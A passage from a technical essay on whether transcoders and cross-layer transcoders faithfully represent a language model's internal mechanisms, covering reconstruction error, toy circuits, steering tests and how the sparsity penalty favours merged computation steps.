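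Part of the difficulty is that a transcoder may have separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, even when a later feature depends only on whether the text is about an animal. The later feature then needs many connections to do something simple. The masked transcoders also take their attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain how those patterns form.

Dunefsky had earlier tried a penalty instead of a mask. He trained a transcoder alongside an existing SAE on the same MLP's output. To make each transcoder feature connect to only a few SAE features, he added the absolute values of the dot products between the transcoder's decoder vectors and the SAE's encoder vectors to the loss. The transcoder features were often polysemantic and their connections looked strange, so he set the idea aside, though he thought further changes might make it work.

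Both attempts change the transcoder, so a sparse table may partly reflect the pressure to have few connections. The same concern applies to language models trained so that most of their own weights are zero. Turner and colleagues report that such models are easier to interpret but somewhat less capable, and that a replication found small, readable circuits that could still misrepresent what the model computes.

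## Weights of the replacement model and mechanisms of the original model

A virtual weight is the product of two vectors that transcoders learned, so it describes the transcoders. It also describes the original model only if the original MLPs compute their outputs in much the same way. Training doesn't measure this similarity, since it only optimizes the transcoders to approximate the MLPs' outputs with few active features, and there may be many ways to do that.

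### How closely the outputs match

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, averaged over the layers. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has an error of 21.7 per cent. It has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

Newer figures for open models are no better. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers for each token, and leaves 27.07 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A JumpReLU version left 32.17 per cent unexplained, with 452 active features. These transcoders have about 1.2 million features each, so they aren't directly comparable with one that has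 10 million. The unexplained variance also differs widely between layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, it was more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and the new method lowered this by less than two percentage points. Virtual weights can't describe connections that run through the unexplained part of the outputs.

Another measure is how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's. The figure of 50 per cent for the 18-layer model comes from deliberately hard prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the task it studies, and concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why it found no circuits of one kind in that model.

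Agreement on the top token is too weak to show that a replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a base model and a reasoning model agree on about 61 per cent of tokens even without a transcoder, because many tokens are easy to predict.

### Why a close match is not enough

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training texts might still have learned a different function from the original model's, and so make errors on other texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that matching outputs is a behavioural test, which two different mechanisms can pass equally well.

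Transcoders have to match the MLP output at every layer, which is a stricter test than matching the model's final output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably makes them the same algorithm. But he shows that a transcoder for a single layer can still get the mechanism wrong.

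Olah's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a transcoder trained on random sparse lists finds them. Olah then made about 5 per cent of the training data copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature that fires on this list and writes all three 1s at once. Using one feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty, but the network has no neuron that does this.

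Suppose a later feature reads only the first output, which in the network depends only on the first number. The new transcoder feature reads all three numbers and has a positive virtual weight to the later feature, so the weights wrongly imply that the second and third numbers help to activate the later feature.

Olah removed the false feature by also penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the network's, although some other features remained slightly off. He calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the derivatives.

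Shabalin and Piotrowski compared derivatives in language models and found that the transcoders' features matched the MLP's behaviour well mainly where they corresponded to single neurons. The other features also depended more on the training run. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, 8,100 corresponded to neurons, and 7,600 of these had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random seed. Only about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 or so had such a match. A virtual weight between two features is hard to treat as a fact about the original model if a second training run wouldn't produce the same two features.

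Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a trained linear correction. The result reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it reproduced the model's predictions more accurately. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, dropping one term from the training loss left the error in the internal states low. But combining some of the trained layers with layers of the target model gave much worse predictions, which suggests that the trained layers depended on one another.

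### Testing the connections by changing features

A more direct test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the original 18-layer model and its local replacement model, freezing attention in both. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, the same values as two vectors of equal length 37 degrees apart. The agreement worsened over later layers, gradually in direction and drastically in size. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction errors.

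They also removed features one at a time from the original model on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the attribution graphs, so the graphs are a useful guide, at least over the few layers involved.

Steering experiments, in which a researcher strengthens or suppresses chosen features, are much less informative about direct connections. The researcher suppresses source A in the original model by subtracting a multiple of A's decoder vector from the stream, then checks whether target T responds by taking the dot product of the stream with T's encoder vector. In the earlier example, A has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1.5 to T, so suppressing A lowers T's pre-activation by 6 (leaving out normalisation and attention heads). This calculation doesn't involve the original model's MLPs,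 and the prediction would hold even if both vectors were random.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, experiments of this kind are "nearly forced" to confirm direct connections. If the intervention covers every layer up to the target's, confirmation is guaranteed. Indirect effects are the real test, because if A excites T and T excites a third feature, the effect on the third feature depends on whether the original MLPs respond to the change as the transcoders predict.

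Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to "36+59=". When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, it confidently answered 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. This supports the whole chain from the digits to the answer. However, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

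These tests were also fairly easy to pass. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to make feature values negative because setting them to zero had too little effect.

### Counting a feature's effect twice

A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, which raises a further problem for steering. Adding each vector at its own layer while the original model runs can count the feature's effect more than once.

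Suppose a feature in layer 2 writes 1 unit along some direction at each of layers 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 3. In the original model, layer 3 writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2, and layer 4 likewise copies layer 3's output. If a researcher adds all three decoder vectors to the running model, layer 2 contributes 1 unit. Layer 3 copies that unit and receives another, so it contributes 2. Layer 4 copies those 2 and receives another, so it contributes 3. The total is 6 instead of 3.

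Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a range of layers, so those layers can't add their own responses. But this also blocks any real effects within the range, and the researchers have to choose where the range ends.

The replacement model doesn't count anything twice, because it has no MLPs to respond. Its virtual weight correctly sums all three decoder vectors. But in this example, two of the three units come from later layers of the original model responding to earlier ones. A residual-direct path in a CLT can therefore correspond to an indirect path in the original model.

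### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

A 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argues that the training of CLTs encourages them to replace computations of several steps with sums of single steps. Its main evidence is a small network whose circuit the researchers built by hand. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and has to decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It does this in two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

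$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

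The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers. The other four handled the remaining inputs. Single-layer transcoders can't skip the second layer in this way, because each has to compute its layer's output from that layer's own input. In the same test, they recovered the second step of the computation.

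The effect on the virtual weights is easiest to see in a simplified version of the CLT, with a first-layer feature $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ that writes 1 unit along the direction of $i$ at the second layer. Suppose that a third layer has a feature that reads this direction:

| Connection | Original circuit | Simplified CLT |
|---|---|---|
| First layer to second layer | 1 from each of four neurons | No active feature in the second layer |
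| First layer to third layer | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer to third layer | 1 | No active feature in the second layer |

Every weight in the last column is exact for the CLT, but the column describes a different circuit from the one in the original network, as an intervention shows. The inputs $1, -1, 1, -1$ make $e$, $g$ and $i$ all equal 1. Erasing $e$ from the original network's stream before the second layer makes $i$ drop to 0. In the CLT, the second layer's output comes directly from the first layer's feature, so it stays at 1.

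#### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

The CLT loss penalizes one feature that writes to several layers less than several separate features that write the same vectors. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Its joined decoder vector has length 2, so with the constant $c$ in the loss set to 1, the penalty is $\tanh(2)\,\lambda \approx 0.96\,\lambda$. Four separate features that write the same vectors would incur a total penalty of $4\tanh(1)\,\lambda \approx 3.05\,\lambda$.

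This saving is desirable when several layers repeat the same step, but it is just as large when the layers perform different steps and the CLT can predict all their outputs from the first layer's input.

The toy case is an imperfect example of the saving. The original network has only 1.25 active neurons on average over the 16 inputs, while the CLT in the paper's detailed analysis had about two active features. This may be because the researchers standardised the outputs. An inactive neuron then corresponds to a negative number instead of zero, and a CLT without biases needs an active feature to produce that number.

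### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, they should rely heavily on features in early layers. The toy model paper reports this pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first layer of its CLT had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

The pattern was weaker in Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhuo and colleagues found that some early layers had more active features than their low reconstruction error would suggest. They give the same explanation, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But the number of active features peaked in layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, so most of the computation hadn't moved to the first layers.

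In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contribution to the top output token came from features in the first two layers. With single-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily over the layers. This is only weak evidence that the CLT skips steps, because early CLT features write to later layers by design. They would also dominate if the CLT had merely merged repetitions.

A case study of the same model gives two conflicting explanations of how it recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer transcoders have one group of features that promotes words related to selling and another that promotes present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar, with some memorisation. The CLT has no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph looks like pure memorisation.

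The verb features also respond to texts other than the licence, firing in the expected place on 11 of 20 new texts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, it shifted the predictions from the present tense to participles such as "publishing" and "printing". However, these features are near the end of the model and act directly on the output scores, so the suppression result is close to a direct effect, which is nearly guaranteed. It doesn't show that the original model computes "sell" through them. The paper calls its evidence from language models preliminary, and nobody knows the true circuit in this case.

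Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible example of a skipped step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders repeat Copenhagen features from layer to layer, but these features also activate a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. When the CLT merges the Copenhagen features, this mutual reinforcement disappears from the graph.

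The two sets of virtual weights therefore lead to different predictions. Under the single-layer weights, suppressing the Denmark features should weaken later Copenhagen features, but the CLT has no later Copenhagen features to weaken. Ameisen and colleagues agree that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

### Whether merged steps are a problem

Merging can be a reasonable summary when several layers only strengthen the same information, because a single feature describes the result more simply and little is lost by leaving out the layers in between. To test whether a later layer depends on what an earlier one wrote, we can prevent the later layer from reading it. The computation should break if the later layer depends on it, as happens in the toy network, and should still work if each layer can do its part without the others.

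Single-layer transcoders would avoid this kind of merging, but they can also learn false mechanisms, as Olah's example shows. Their errors accumulate too. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, single-layer transcoders had lower errors than CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their errors then grew slightly faster than the CLTs'. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types performed similarly in an image classifier, and that both did worse when they replaced all the layers.

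One reader of an early write-up of the toy model argued that a one-layer CLT could represent the task faithfully, because a single MLP layer is enough to compute the answer. Georg Lange, one of its authors, replied that no one-layer CLT could be faithful to this network, because the network's circuit has two steps, and that the purpose of a CLT is to help people understand how the original model solves a task.

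Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested trying numbers other than $+1$ and $-1$. Trying other numbers exposes a difference in the simplified CLT. With inputs $1.5, -1.5, 0, 0$, the original network has $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while the CLT feature gives 0. Lange liked the suggestion but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two models could multiply any numbers correctly and still use different methods.

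The preferred remedy is to penalise the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to more layers increases the penalty. One reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. That is unsurprising if the sum stays inside the tanh function, because in the example with four layers the penalty would rise only from $0.96\,\lambda$ to just under $\lambda$, still far below the $3.05\,\lambda$ for four separate features.

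Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would reduce the compute needed for training and rule out the longest shortcuts, although a CLT could still merge different steps within those few layers.
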